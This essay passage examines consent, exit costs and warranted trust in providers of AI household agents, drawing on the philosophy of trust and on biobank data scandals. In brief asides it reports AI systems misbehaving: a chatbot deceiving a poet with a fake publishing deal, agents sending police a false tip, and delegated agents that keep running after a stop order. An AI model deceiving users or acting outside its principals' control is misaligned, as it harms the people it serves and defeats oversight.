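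The test is useful for AI agents because its result depends on who removed the alternatives. Suppose a family's insurance broker retires and a new company offers them an agent. The company has taken nothing away, and the family can consent even if no other broker will take them on. Now suppose their bank closes its branches and telephone lines and tells customers to use its agent or go without service. The bank has made it hard to refuse and then treats acceptance as permission. If its customers were entitled to the old service, or cannot realistically move to another bank, their consent does little to justify what the agent does. The bank could make that consent much stronger by keeping a human service at the same price.

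An employee whose boss requires her to let an agent read her email is under even more pressure, because she may lose her job if she refuses. She may fear this even if her boss never mentions dismissal. Bioethicists have the same worry about doctors who recruit their own patients for studies, since a patient may fear worse care if he declines. An employer may have good reasons to introduce the agent, but it should defend the requirement as a workplace rule rather than cite consent that its staff had to give.

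### Arbitrary control

Someone can consent voluntarily and still end up in another's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives preventing such domination as one possible reason to require informed consent. This concern may explain why some people think nobody can waive the right to withdraw. A research participant who freely gave up that right would still be under the researcher's control afterwards.

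The entry raises an objection to this rationale. If inspectors watched doctors so closely that no doctor could get away with mistreating a patient, patients would not be under arbitrary control, but doctors would still need their consent. So protection from domination cannot be the only reason to ask for consent.

The option to leave restrains a provider only if the provider would lose something and the user could bear the consequences. A household with three comparable agents to choose from can credibly threaten to switch. If it depends on one agent for its insurance, savings and tax records, the provider can raise its fees or weaken its commitments and still expect the household to stay.

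### Leaving an AI agent

A biobank donor who withdraws usually loses nothing she was using. But a household that stops using its AI agent may have to rebuild the arrangements the agent was managing, and some effects of the agent's actions will remain.

Contracts are the clearest example. If the agent signed a one-year policy on Tuesday and the family dismisses it on Wednesday, the policy still binds them, because the insurer relied on the signature. Their position is like that of a donor whose data are already in a published study, except that the family may have to keep paying. A cooling-off period would help if it starts when a person receives notice of the contract. If it starts when the agent signs, it may end before anyone has read the notice. Tasks that the agent has passed to other agents may also continue if, as Jenkins and colleagues warned, the message to stop does not reach those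 agents.

The family may also depend on the provider for its records. After three years, the agent may hold the only organised account of the family's claims, renewal dates and correspondence. If the family cannot take these records to a competitor in a usable form, it will have to start again when it leaves. The provider should therefore give departing users a copy of their records and a list of every contract still in force, then delete what it no longer needs. It should also keep existing policies running while the family finds a replacement, since stopping everything at once could leave the house uninsured.

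People may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. The person who used to compare policies may forget what to look for, and the children may never learn. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites research in which automated advice weakened the judgement of people who still had formal authority to decide. That research concerns professionals, and a family that has always renewed its policy without reading it has little skill to lose. But families that did compare policies will find it harder to spot a bad switch and to manage without the agent.

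Turning off one agent does not necessarily take a person out of the system either. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) thinks that two common ways to avoid data collection, switching off certain settings and not using the service at all, rest on false choices. Someone who hides their location from a social network may still have to reveal it to a taxi app, and giving up a smartphone can mean losing touch with one's community. Kane also describes collective forms of refusal, such as Californian rideshare drivers organising against self-driving cars. These seem more likely to create new alternatives, since a bank that would not reopen its branches over one departing customer might do so if a few thousand complained together.

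### The illusion of opting

Ji argues that AI systems can cause a subtler loss of choice by making drifting look like opting. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for big decisions that change the person who makes them, cannot be undone, and leave behind an awareness of the life not chosen. She contrasted it with drifting, in which people enter a future through inertia or circumstance. In Ji's account, a person picks from a ranked list, but the system has already shaped which futures seem realistic or worth wanting, even if the list offers many options.

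Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised them, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000 yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. When no agent came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. Plain deception explains most of what went wrong in this case. Ji's other example fits the theory better. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree was supposed to lead to.

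Most insurance decisions are too small for this worry, but some decisions about savings are not. Suppose the household's agent offers three retirement plans, labelled "cautious", "balanced" and "adventurous", and the family picks the middle one. They may never have discussed whether one parent should work less now and retire later, because none of the plans included that option. A human adviser could narrow their view in the same way, and many families reach retirement with little planning and no advice. Ji makes a conceptual argument and does not measure whether AI makes this problem worse.

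The family's consent may still be valid, because they know what the plan is and can refuse it. But if the agent has influenced what they want, their satisfaction ten years later is weaker evidence that it served them well. A provider could reduce the problem by having the agent ask about the family's aims before it shows any plans, and by saying clearly what they cannot learn from its forecasts.

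### People who never agreed

Consent releases the other party only from duties owed to the person who consents. A user can therefore let the provider read her own bank statements, but she cannot release it from its duties to anyone else.

If one partner in a household clicks "I agree", the other has not agreed to let an agent move his savings or send his medical records to an insurer. The provider should ask him separately, and he should be able to refuse without cancelling his partner's arrangement. Friends whose messages the agent reads have not agreed either. The police department that received a false tip from Anthropic's agents had not consented to it, and no user could have consented on the department's behalf.

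Most effects on other people don't require their consent. The family's old insurer loses a customer when the agent switches policies, but it had no right to keep the family's business. Changes to traffic rules can affect how many people die on the roads, but nobody thinks every citizen must agree to them first. Fair and lawful rules, made by people who have to answer for them, usually justify such effects. A user's consent doesn't make the rules fair or lawful, or make anyone answerable for them.

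The people an agent makes decisions about are the most exposed. An insurer that uses an agent might let it set premiums or reject claims. The insurer has accepted the provider's terms, but the claimant may not know that an agent is involved. Ji notes that research on human oversight tends to focus on the professional who uses the system, and argues that the person subject to the decision also needs a chance to understand and question it. Some researchers propose telling such people what they would have to change to get a different result. That would help a claimant who had left out a document. But a woman who learns that her premium would fall if she moved to another postcode still needs someone at the insurer who can hear her objection to pricing by postcode.

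## When trust in an institution is warranted

A household that cannot get an explanation of how its AI agent decides needs a trustworthy provider and good evidence that the provider is trustworthy. Ruth read an independent audit and still ended up with a dishonest provider. Colin happened to find an honest one, but the cheerful messages he liked from his agent were not good evidence that the provider was honest. The evidence must also be easy for a busy family to find, because few people will investigate a company before they insure their house.

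### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed if it doesn't ring, but they cannot sensibly feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows the philosopher Annette Baier in using this difference to separate trust from mere reliance. According to *Finding Trust in Government* (Faulkner, 2018), trust is also given willingly, whereas people sometimes rely on something because they have no choice.

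By this distinction, the household relies on the agent but trusts the provider. "Can we trust it?" then asks both whether the software works and whether the provider will keep its promises. Most families have no experience judging language models, but they have dealt with banks, builders and insurers for years.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever is trusted. The encyclopedia entry calls trust justified if it rests on good evidence and well-grounded if the trusted person is trustworthy. Ruth's trust was justified but not well-grounded, and Colin's was the reverse. Users have to decide before they know whether their trust is well-grounded, so the useful standard is warranted trust, which means trust held for reasons that are good evidence of trustworthiness. Ruth met this standard but was unlucky.

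It may also matter why the provider behaves well. Faulkner describes "predictive" trust, in which one person expects another to do something, perhaps because the other fears the consequences of failing to. In "affective" trust, the person also expects the other to act because someone is counting on them. Predictive trust is probably enough for home insurance. A family loses nothing if its provider refuses secret commissions only because it fears a fine, but the family then needs to know that the fine is real and will still exist next year.

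### Competence, honesty and reliability

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks public debate pays too much attention to how much people trust institutions. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), she gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades and whose clients would not have benefited from trusting him more. She thinks people should place trust and mistrust well, by judging whether others are competent at the relevant tasks, honest in their claims and commitments, and reliable in both.

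An AI provider can pass one part of this test and fail another. It might evaluate each update expertly but lie about its commissions, or be honest but not know how to evaluate a language model. It might also be honest and competent for a year, then dismiss the staff who ran the evaluations. The judgement must also concern the matter at hand. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of the influence of O'Neill's work, quotes her as asking for evidence about "the relevant matters". A bank's good record with savings is therefore weak evidence that it can supervise an AI agent.

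O'Neill's test sets out what people should look for but not how to find it. Publishing more information may not help because, as she points out, people without much time or knowledge often cannot access, understand or assess it. Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions* (2023) describes how institutions themselves become opaque, as when patients cannot see how a health service reached a decision about them. If people cannot tell what an institution is committed to, they cannot know whether to trust it. They rarely want to watch it all the time, but they want to be able to check when something seems wrong.

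A household may use an AI agent that nobody can yet fully explain. The company running it could still easily disclose who approves the agent's updates, which tests they must pass and who pays the company commission. If it keeps these facts secret, the household has almost nothing to judge the company by.

O'Neill also thinks that rules and regulators cannot replace a good culture inside an institution. She may be right, but outsiders cannot easily see that culture. Her co-author James Bardrick, who then ran the bank Citi in Britain, reports that Citi scored particularly well on honesty and competence in an assessment by the Banking Standards Board, on which he and O'Neill both sat. He also reports that some employees still felt considerable pressure to perform in the short term. A customer might learn more from this admission than from the scores, since companies have less reason to invent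 faults than strengths, although admitting a small fault can also improve a company's image.

### Whether anyone can trust an institution

In a passage from his 2002 book that InterPARES Trust reproduces, the political scientist Russell Hardin says that I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. He calls this "encapsulated interest". An insurance broker who hopes to keep a family as clients for twenty years has a reason to find them good policies, whether or not she likes the family.

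The strength of that reason depends partly on whether the family would notice bad service. Suppose a provider earns £120 a year from a family that would stay for five more years if well served. An insurer offers the provider £200 to recommend a poor policy, and the family will leave at once if it finds out. The provider risks £600 to gain £200, so on average it profits from cheating whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. The family may not find out until it makes a claim, if at all, so the hope of keeping a customer restrains this provider less than it restrains a restaurant from serving bad food.

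The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in maintaining the relationship and serves many of their interests, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Similarly, a provider might find a family excellent insurance so that it can keep collecting the family's bank statements and selling what it learns from them. Evidence that a provider wants to keep its customers is therefore useful but incomplete, because the household also needs to know why the provider wants to keep them.

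Hardin doubts that his account can extend to large institutions, because people would need to know the interests of the officials who run them, and hardly anyone does. Faulkner quotes Hardin's conclusion that trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies. If he is right, a household has the same difficulty with an AI company, since the household does not know who approves the updates or what that person's bonus depends on. Hardin does not think society must collapse as a result. In *Government without trust* (2013), he considers whether public trust in government is declining simply because a globalised economy depends less on government.

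Faulkner replies that trust does not have to rest on a calculation of interests. If two friends arrange to meet in a café, the one who arrives first expects the other to come because they made a plan and he is waiting. Unless she is always late, he can presume she will do what she ought to. Citizens can have similar expectations of people in public office.

Trusting someone because of their role works well when the role's duties are familiar. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon's finances still knows roughly what surgeons owe their patients, and that a surgeon who ignores those duties may lose her licence. Providing AI agents is a much newer role, and a user may expect the company to put customers first when it never agreed to do so. Users therefore have grounds for this kind of trust only if the provider has accepted definite duties and somebody enforces them.

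### Confidence and built-in distrust

Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes confidence from trust. People who leave home every morning without a weapon show confidence, because they expect things to go well without considering an alternative. Trust involves a choice. Parents who leave their child with a new babysitter could have stayed at home, and they will regret their decision if the evening goes badly. Luhmann adds that a choice calls for trust only if the possible harm is greater than the advantage. Letting an AI agent handle home insurance fits this description, since a family might save a few hundred pounds or lose many thousands.

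Luhmann gives the example of elections, which may turn confidence in politicians into trust because voters can choose. That trust may revert to confidence if people decide that voting changes nothing. Similarly, a household that can choose between three agents and a human broker can trust one of them, while a customer whose bank offers only its own agent can at best have confidence in it. That confidence might be correct, but people who see no alternative have little reason to collect evidence about their only option.

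Ursin and colleagues answer Hardin's doubt by drawing on the sociologist Claus Offe and the philosopher Harald Grimen. An institution can make trust in it reasonable by building mistrust into its routines. Clients then do not need to know the staff or their motives, because strict internal controls are likely to catch anyone who misbehaves. For example, many firms require two people to approve a large payment. This safeguard does not require either person to be exceptionally honest, provided they are unlikely to steal together.

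This idea has a political precedent. Warren, in his *Introduction* to a book on democracy and trust, explains that liberal democracy grew out of distrust of political and religious authorities, and that its early reforms were meant to limit their discretion. An AI provider could do something similar by preventing engineers from approving their own updates, and by not paying the people who approve an update more when it goes out on time.

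Internal controls can catch a dishonest employee, but they are much less useful when the whole company profits from the dishonesty. If secret commissions pay everyone's salary, requiring a second signature will not stop the commissions. The household therefore also needs a check by someone outside the company who would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

Outside checkers need checking too, and no layer of checking will be perfect, however many are added. The household can still be much safer if the checkers have different interests. A regulator, a consumer group and the insurer that would have to pay for the agent's mistakes could all miss the same problem, but they are less likely to hide it together than three departments of one company are.

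Some philosophers would say that so much checking replaces trust. According to the encyclopedia entry, the more we monitor and constrain someone, the less we trust them. But the household does not do the monitoring and still has to trust those who do. Checks can also have drawbacks. O'Neill and Bardrick warn that too much regulation encourages a culture in which staff comply with the rules and do nothing more. A provider might then run every required test and ignore a danger that no test covers. This is a reason to choose checks carefully, but Madoff's clients would have been better off with more of them.

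### What an outsider can judge

Users cannot see trustworthiness directly, so they have to rely on signs of it. In *Proxies of Trustworthiness*, Kate Harvey and Graeme Laurie call signs such as consent and openness proxies, because an institution that uses them acts as if it were trustworthy. These signs do not prove that it is, since con artists are also good at producing them.

Each proxy also has its own weakness. A consent form means less as a project moves away from what the form described. Anonymisation lowers the risk that someone will identify a donor but cannot remove it. Public engagement never reaches everyone, and some people it reaches will not get what they want. Openness requires giving outsiders information they can use, not just putting documents online. Accountability reassures people that mistakes will have consequences, so it offers little reassurance if nobody has ever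 faced any.

Harvey and Laurie describe a French drug trial in which one volunteer died. The consent form included a promise to tell participants about any significant new information that could affect their willingness to continue, but when one participant became seriously ill, nobody told the others. The promise was a good sign that the researchers intended to keep people informed, but it turned out to be misleading.

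Harvey and Laurie also argue that a scandal does not always mean that trust in the whole system was misplaced. If the system finds the people responsible and holds them to account, it has done part of what people trusted it to do. A regulator that has never punished a provider could be overseeing an honest industry or failing to notice a dishonest one, so the household has more reason to trust a regulator that has found faults before.

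Users can also get evidence from people they already trust. Alfano and Huijts argue in *Trust in Institutions and Governance* that if Carla trusts Ben's judgement about insurance, and Ben trusts Dee, then Carla has some reason to trust Dee. Someone who is good at a task is usually better than average at recognising others who are good at it. Carla has more reason to trust Dee if Ben vouches for her, which Alfano and Huijts define as making himself accountable for her failures. An independent broker who recommends an AI agent and promises to help with any problems has vouched for it, unlike a celebrity who appears in an advertisement for it.

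Alfano and Huijts recommend that institutions give the people they affect a real say, answer their questions openly, and include a variety of people among the decision-makers. They cite experiments about plans to store carbon dioxide underground, in which people trusted the decision-makers more if both industry and environmental groups had a say, but not if only one did. This result supports listening to people who disagree, but the experiments measured what raises trust, and a company could use the same methods to win trust it did not deserve. Alfano and Huijts warn against consultation as "window dressing" and consider distrust reasonable when an authority has already made up its mind.

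Suppose the household finds two reviews of its agent. One reviewer reports that the agent nearly always keeps flood cover, and the other reports that the agent often drops it. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree.

The household may not understand the statistics, but it can see whether one reviewer answers the other's objections. It can ask what other experts think, though ten who only repeat the first reviewer's opinion add no further support for it. It can check the reviewers' qualifications and what people who assess experts think of them. It can also find out who paid for each review and how often each reviewer has been right before.

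Goldman's point about past records is especially helpful because laypeople can sometimes check a prediction they could not have made. Most people cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen, but they can watch the sky on the predicted day. A family that cannot test a language model can likewise understand how many of an agent's customers made a flood claim and how many of those received nothing. But this evidence takes years to collect, and some of it will concern versions of the model no longer in use. Goldman did not think his tests would always settle a dispute, but they give a careful layperson a better chance than guessing.

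### What surveys of trust measure

People trust universities and hospitals with their biological samples far more than they trust companies. Domaradzki and Pawlikowski collected figures from several countries in their review of public attitudes to biobanks, and Dive, Critchley and colleagues (2020) surveyed 750 Australians by telephone for *Public trust and global biobank networks*. The studies asked different questions, so their figures are more useful for comparing two kinds of institution within one country than for comparing countries.

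| Country | Universities, hospitals or public institutes | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 92% trust academic and medical researchers | 75% trust drug company researchers |
| Canada | 45% trust academic researchers | 6% trust private biobanks |
| Scotland | 97% trust university hospitals | 6% trust for-profit organisations |
| China | 37.7% trust hospital research institutions | 2% trust for-profit research companies |
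| Australia | 94% would donate to a biobank in a public research institution | 57% would donate to one linked to a drug company |

These results do not show that universities deserve more trust, because most respondents knew little about the institutions they were judging. Only 26.4% of the Australians thought they knew enough about medical research involving biobanks. In Jordan, only about a quarter of people knew anything about biobanks, yet 98% supported setting up a national one. By Goldman's reasoning, a thousand such opinions add little evidence if they all come from the same general impression that universities are good and companies are greedy.

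The Australian survey also had a response rate between 6% and 9%, and people who answer a long telephone survey about medical research may trust researchers more than others do. Dive and colleagues treat willingness to donate as a sign of trust but accept that altruism or familiarity could also explain it. Someone who doubts a hospital might still donate to it to help patients.

The preference for universities could still be correct. Hardin's account gives some reason for it, since a company may profit from uses of a sample that its donor would oppose. But academics have interests too. One of the Norwegians who had left HUNT told Ursin and colleagues that doctors prefer to study diseases that bring money and prestige. To find out whether the public's trust is warranted, researchers would have to compare it with how universities and companies behave, such as how often each breaks its promises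 to donors under equally close outside scrutiny.

Some of the distrust in these surveys is better founded than the trust. Domaradzki and Pawlikowski report low trust among African Americans, Native Americans and other minorities, which they attribute to experiences of colonisation, eugenics and medical experiments. People who distrust researchers for these reasons are responding to what institutions did. Their distrust may be out of date for a particular biobank, but the biobank would need to show them what has changed.

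Many of the Australians surveyed did not want to rely on an institution's reputation alone, and 85% wanted an ethics committee to approve future research on their samples. This demand was sensible, though few of them could have known how well such committees work. The household would learn little about the one company whose agent it is considering, even from a perfectly accurate survey of companies in general.

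### How sure a household needs to be

Good evidence makes it more likely that a provider will honour the household's trust, but how likely is likely enough? In 1990 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the other party honours the trust, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't. Trusting is worthwhile if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

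*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is the same as:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent will save the household £300 if the provider honours its trust and cost it £6,000 if the provider doesn't. Delegating is then worthwhile on average only if *p*, the probability that the provider honours that trust, is greater than 6,000 / 6,300, or about 0.952. A provider that is probably honest is not good enough, because one bad outcome would cancel out twenty good ones.

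Suppose also that, before looking at any particular provider, the household thinks nine in ten are good, so *p* starts at 0.90. That is below 0.952, so the household should not yet rely on the agent. It then learns that its provider has passed an audit, which 95% of good providers pass. How much this raises *p* depends on what share of bad providers also pass.

Imagine 1,000 providers, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. The audit passes 855 of the good ones. If it is lenient and also passes 60 of the bad ones, then 855 of the 915 that pass are good, and *p* rises only to 0.934. If it is strict and passes only 20 of the bad ones, 855 of 875 are good, and *p* rises to 0.977.

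A guarantee instead lowers the threshold for *p*. If it reduces the household's possible loss to £1,500, *p* only has to be greater than 1,500 / 1,800, or 0.833, so the household could rely on the agent even without an audit.

| What the household has | Chance that trust is honoured | Chance it needs | Average result | Worth relying on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit or guarantee | 0.900 | 0.952 | Loses £330 | No |
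| A lenient audit | 0.934 | 0.952 | Loses £113 | No |
| A strict audit | 0.977 | 0.952 | Gains £156 | Yes |
| A guarantee but no audit | 0.900 | 0.833 | Gains £120 | Yes |

Good providers pass both audits equally often, so an audit's usefulness depends on what share of bad providers it fails. In this example, that share must be more than about 57%. A provider that advertises "independently audited" should therefore also say how many companies have failed the same audit. Two lenient audits would raise *p* to 0.958, just above what the household needs, but only if the second auditor made a separate judgement. If the second auditor relied on the first one's report, *p* would stay at 0.934.

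A provider that cheats its customers may also refuse to honor its guarantee. In the example, the guarantee makes the agent worth using only if the provider pays in more than about 73% of the cases where it should. A guarantee backed by an insurer, or by money that a third party holds, is therefore worth more than one backed only by the provider.

The starting figure of 0.90 matters just as much, and a household has little to base it on when the industry is new. If only half of all providers were good, even a provider that passed the strict audit would have a *p* of 0.826, which is too low with or without the guarantee.

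The example also assumes that a good provider's agent never makes a serious mistake. If such an agent made one for one household in thirty, *p* after the strict audit would fall from 0.977 to 0.945, and the household should not rely on the agent. The household therefore needs evidence about how often the agent fails, as well as evidence that the company is honest.

Coleman's rule treats every pound as equally important. A family that could not recover from losing £6,000 should require a higher *p* than the rule does, and a rich one might accept a lower *p* to save time. Luhmann might also object that people hardly ever decide whom to trust by calculation. That is true, and few families could estimate these numbers, but the calculation still shows which facts would change the decision.

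The rule tests whether an arrangement is prudent, not whether consent to it is valid. A family can validly consent to an imprudent arrangement, and it can benefit from one it never validly consented to.

### Conditions for warranted trust

A household's trust in its provider is warranted to the extent that it has good evidence that the following conditions hold. Some conditions can partly make up for others. For instance, a household with a reliable guarantee can accept a weaker audit.

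1. **Aligned interests.** The provider earns more by serving the household than by cheating it. This is Hardin's reason for trust, and the household can look for evidence in how the provider makes its money. A subscription is a better sign than a commission from insurers, provided the company does not also sell the household's data.

2. **Independent checks able to find fault.** Somebody whom the provider cannot dismiss tests its conduct and each new version of its agent. Offe and Grimen's reply to Hardin depends on checks that work, and the lenient audit shows how little a pass can mean. The best evidence is a record of providers that have failed.

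3. **Disclosure of failures.** The provider reports serious mistakes, including those that customers have not noticed. Otherwise users cannot judge its honesty, as O'Neill recommends, or its past record, as Goldman does. The reports should give the number of customers affected and be short enough for a family to understand.

4. **Sanctions and compensation.** A provider that breaks its promises loses more than it gained, and the household gets its money back. Sanctions give the provider a reason to behave well even when few customers would notice if it didn't, while compensation reduces *L*. Someone other than the provider should decide whether it has to pay.

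5. **Stable terms.** The provider cannot change its fees, its limits or its use of the household's data without notice and, for important changes, new consent. O'Neill's test requires reliability over time, and an audit of last year's promises is poor evidence about this year's. If the terms change, the household has to judge the provider again.

6. **A usable exit.** The household can leave at a reasonable cost, with its records and without losing its insurance cover. In Luhmann's terms, this lets it trust the provider rather than merely have confidence in it. It also limits how much the household can lose after the first bad sign, and gives the provider a reason to keep its customers satisfied.

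## How trusted data institutions broke or changed their terms

Universities, governments and companies have used people's blood, DNA or medical records in ways those people did not expect. Five cases since 1990 test the conditions for warranted trust, especially independent checks, disclosure of failures and stable terms.

### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai, a Native American people of about 650, live in the Grand Canyon. Many of them had diabetes, and around 1990 they hoped researchers at Arizona State University could help. John Martin, an anthropologist who had known them for years, brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, and researchers took blood from more than 200 people. The consent form allowed studies of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but many donors understood the research was about diabetes.

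The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. Scientists at the university and elsewhere then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. The Havasupai believe their people began in the canyon, so the migration research contradicted their account of who they are.

They found out by chance in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, went to a doctoral student's talk at the university and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land and sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the donors' consent covered the later studies.

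Markow defended the work as good science that the broadly worded consent form allowed. The form's wording covers schizophrenia but not migration, which is not a disorder. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals, Markow raised the idea of studying schizophrenia before the blood collection began, and Martin told her that the tribe would probably not be interested. If so, the researchers could have asked the donors about schizophrenia research but did not. By Dougherty's principle, the university could not then use the donors' signatures to justify research the donors would have refused.

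Nobody had to report back to the donors either. If the samples had been treated as an entrustment, as Tindana and colleagues propose, the researchers would have had to report back, and the tribe would not have depended on one member happening to hear a relevant talk.

### Iceland's Health Sector Database

In December 1998 Iceland's parliament allowed the government to license one company to put the whole population's health records into a central database. In 2000 the government gave an exclusive twelve-year licence to deCODE genetics, a private company that already had a research deal with the drug maker Roche. The law presumed consent, so a person's records would go into the database unless they objected. Anyone who objected after their records had been entered could stop new entries but not remove old ones.

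About 20,000 people, or 7% of the population, opted out, and some doctors refused to hand over their patients' records. Polls suggested that most Icelanders supported the plan, and parliament had debated it at length. Public support and parliamentary debate make a respectable democratic case for the database, but they do not show that any particular person had consented. Silence after the HUNT letter did not show this either.

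Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir wanted to keep her dead father's records out of Iceland's health database. Officials refused because the law let people object only on their own behalf. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour, holding that his records could reveal facts about her and that the law had too few safeguards to secure the privacy it guaranteed.

Nobody ever built the database. deCODE continued its research by asking volunteers for written consent, and by its own count more than half of Iceland's adults have joined its studies. Presuming consent therefore seems to have been both unnecessary and objectionable, although people who volunteer for a genetic study may not be willing to share all their medical records. The company went bankrupt in 2009, with two years left on the original licence, so if the database had existed, Icelanders would have had to worry about what would happen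 to it.

### England's care.data

England's care.data scheme was lawful from the start, because a 2012 act let a national information centre collect patients' records from GPs without asking the patients. NHS England planned to link these records to hospital data for research and planning. Patients could opt out.

In January 2014 NHS England sent 26.5 million households a leaflet about its care.data scheme. The leaflet did not name the scheme or include an opt-out form, and in a BBC poll the following month fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that the predecessor of the Health and Social Care Information Centre had supplied records of hospital stays by 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, who used them in research for insurers. NHS England postponed the scheme. The information centre later admitted that it had not acted on about 700,000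 objections to its data sharing because it had no working system for doing so.

The government closed care.data in July 2016, when Fiona Caldicott, the national data guardian, published a review of consent and data security. Graeme Laurie, Pam Carter and Mary Dixon-Woods attributed the failure to the lack of a "social licence". People had accepted that GPs would share records to treat them, but legal permission for other uses did not by itself make those uses acceptable.

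NHS England could have avoided much of this with a better leaflet, because it knew in 2014 who would receive the data and how people could opt out. But a better leaflet would also have led more people to opt out and wrongly believe that their objections had been processed.

### The sale of 23andMe

Customers of the American company 23andMe mailed in saliva samples and received reports on their ancestry and health. About 80% of its more than 15 million customers also agreed to let it use their data for research, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and put its customers' data up for sale with its other assets.

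23andMe offered to hire a "data representative" for its customers. Federal and state officials wanted an ombudsman appointed through the court instead, and Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Agrees to Back a Privacy Advocate for Customer DNA Data* (2025) reports that the company agreed. This was the right change because a representative on the company's payroll would have had a reason to approve the sale.

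In a report that Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025) describes as more than 200 pages long, the ombudsman could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies. The doubt was greatest for customers who had joined before June 2022, when the company added a statement that it might sell customers' data in a bankruptcy. White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale* quotes the ombudsman's view that separate, affirmative consent from customers would be the "optimal solution" for their privacy. MedTech Dive reports that five states argued their genetic privacy laws required such consent.

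In June 2025, Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale of 23andMe without requiring customers' consent. The buyer was the TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up the month before. The judge wrote that the deal "involves a sale of customer data only in a technical sense". This is partly right, because TTAM planned to use the data for medical research and promised to improve the privacy policies and let customers keep deleting their data.

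But an auction decided which of two very different organisations would hold 15 million people's DNA data. TTAM paid $305 million, and Global News reports that it outbid Regeneron, a drug company that had already agreed to buy most of the business. Regeneron had also promised to respect the privacy policies, and might have kept its word. The founder's return wasn't obviously reassuring, since she had led 23andMe in 2023 when hackers obtained data about 6.9 million customers.

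The ombudsman served as an independent check but could only advise. The only remedy customers controlled was to leave. The company's interim chief executive testified that about 1.9 million had asked it to delete their data by June 2025. Deletion could not remove their data from completed research.

### UK Biobank's disputes over access

UK Biobank's donors agreed to health-related research, including by companies. Until early 2006, UK Biobank's website said that insurance companies would not get even anonymised data. In 2023 *The Observer* reported that companies in the insurance sector had since used the data. UK Biobank replied that the old statement no longer applied because it came before the main recruitment, and donors had received revised information when they enrolled.

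By that account, UK Biobank did not break any term that donors had signed. But someone who decided to volunteer after hearing the first promise could easily have missed its removal. Somebody should have told donors plainly that the promise had been removed.

Another dispute concerned UK Biobank's honesty more than access to its data. In October 2024 The Guardian reported on secret footage in which members of a far-right network claimed to have UK Biobank data. In *A message to our participants* (2024), UK Biobank called the article "highly misleading and irresponsible". It said that a "full" investigation had found no misuse and that it believed the group was talking about published statistics. The next day its chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote to a senior doctor that inquiries were continuing. UK Biobank may well have been right about the data, but it could not yet know that, and donors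 had no way to tell.

### UK Biobank's data for sale

For twelve years, approved researchers downloaded copies of UK Biobank's data, without names or addresses, to their own computers. Their contract required them to keep the data safe and delete them afterwards. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how scientists accidentally posted data about more than 400,000 participants online. A reporter working with a volunteer found the volunteer's hospital diagnoses using only a month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

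Collins (2026) told donors that in 14 years UK Biobank had found no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, reply that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification and that UK Biobank played this down. Both statements can be true, because someone who identified a donor in order to harm them would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

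On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, an online marketplace. The inquiry that UK Biobank (2026) published in June describes three listings, one of which offered records on all 500,000 participants. In two cases the hospitals involved said that people not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but it relies heavily on what the hospitals told it, which it cannot verify.

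From 2024, most researchers had to work on UK Biobank's online platform, which blocked them from downloading the original files but let them download their results. Nobody checked whether a "results" file contained individual donors' records, so a researcher could alter the data slightly and export them as results. Naomi Allen, the chief scientist, blamed "rogue researchers", according to Computing's *UK Biobank data listed for sale in China in apparent breach*. The researchers did break their contract, but UK Biobank had already listed the loss of data as its highest strategic risk and was relying on training and good faith to prevent it.

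The inquiry is unusually frank. It includes an apology and an outside expert's opinion that UK Biobank might never have learned of the listings without the tip-off. It also criticises the delay in telling people. The full board heard after a week, and many donors learned from the news before UK Biobank wrote to them. But the inquiry was only partly independent. The chair of the access committee was a member, and UK Biobank's general counsel was both its secretary and one of the executives it interviewed.

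By 22 May, 158 donors had confirmed that they were leaving UK Biobank, about one in 2,700 of those it could contact. Another 109 had asked to withdraw but had not yet confirmed. The low number may reflect support for the research, but donors who left could not retrieve any copy of their data that someone had already taken.

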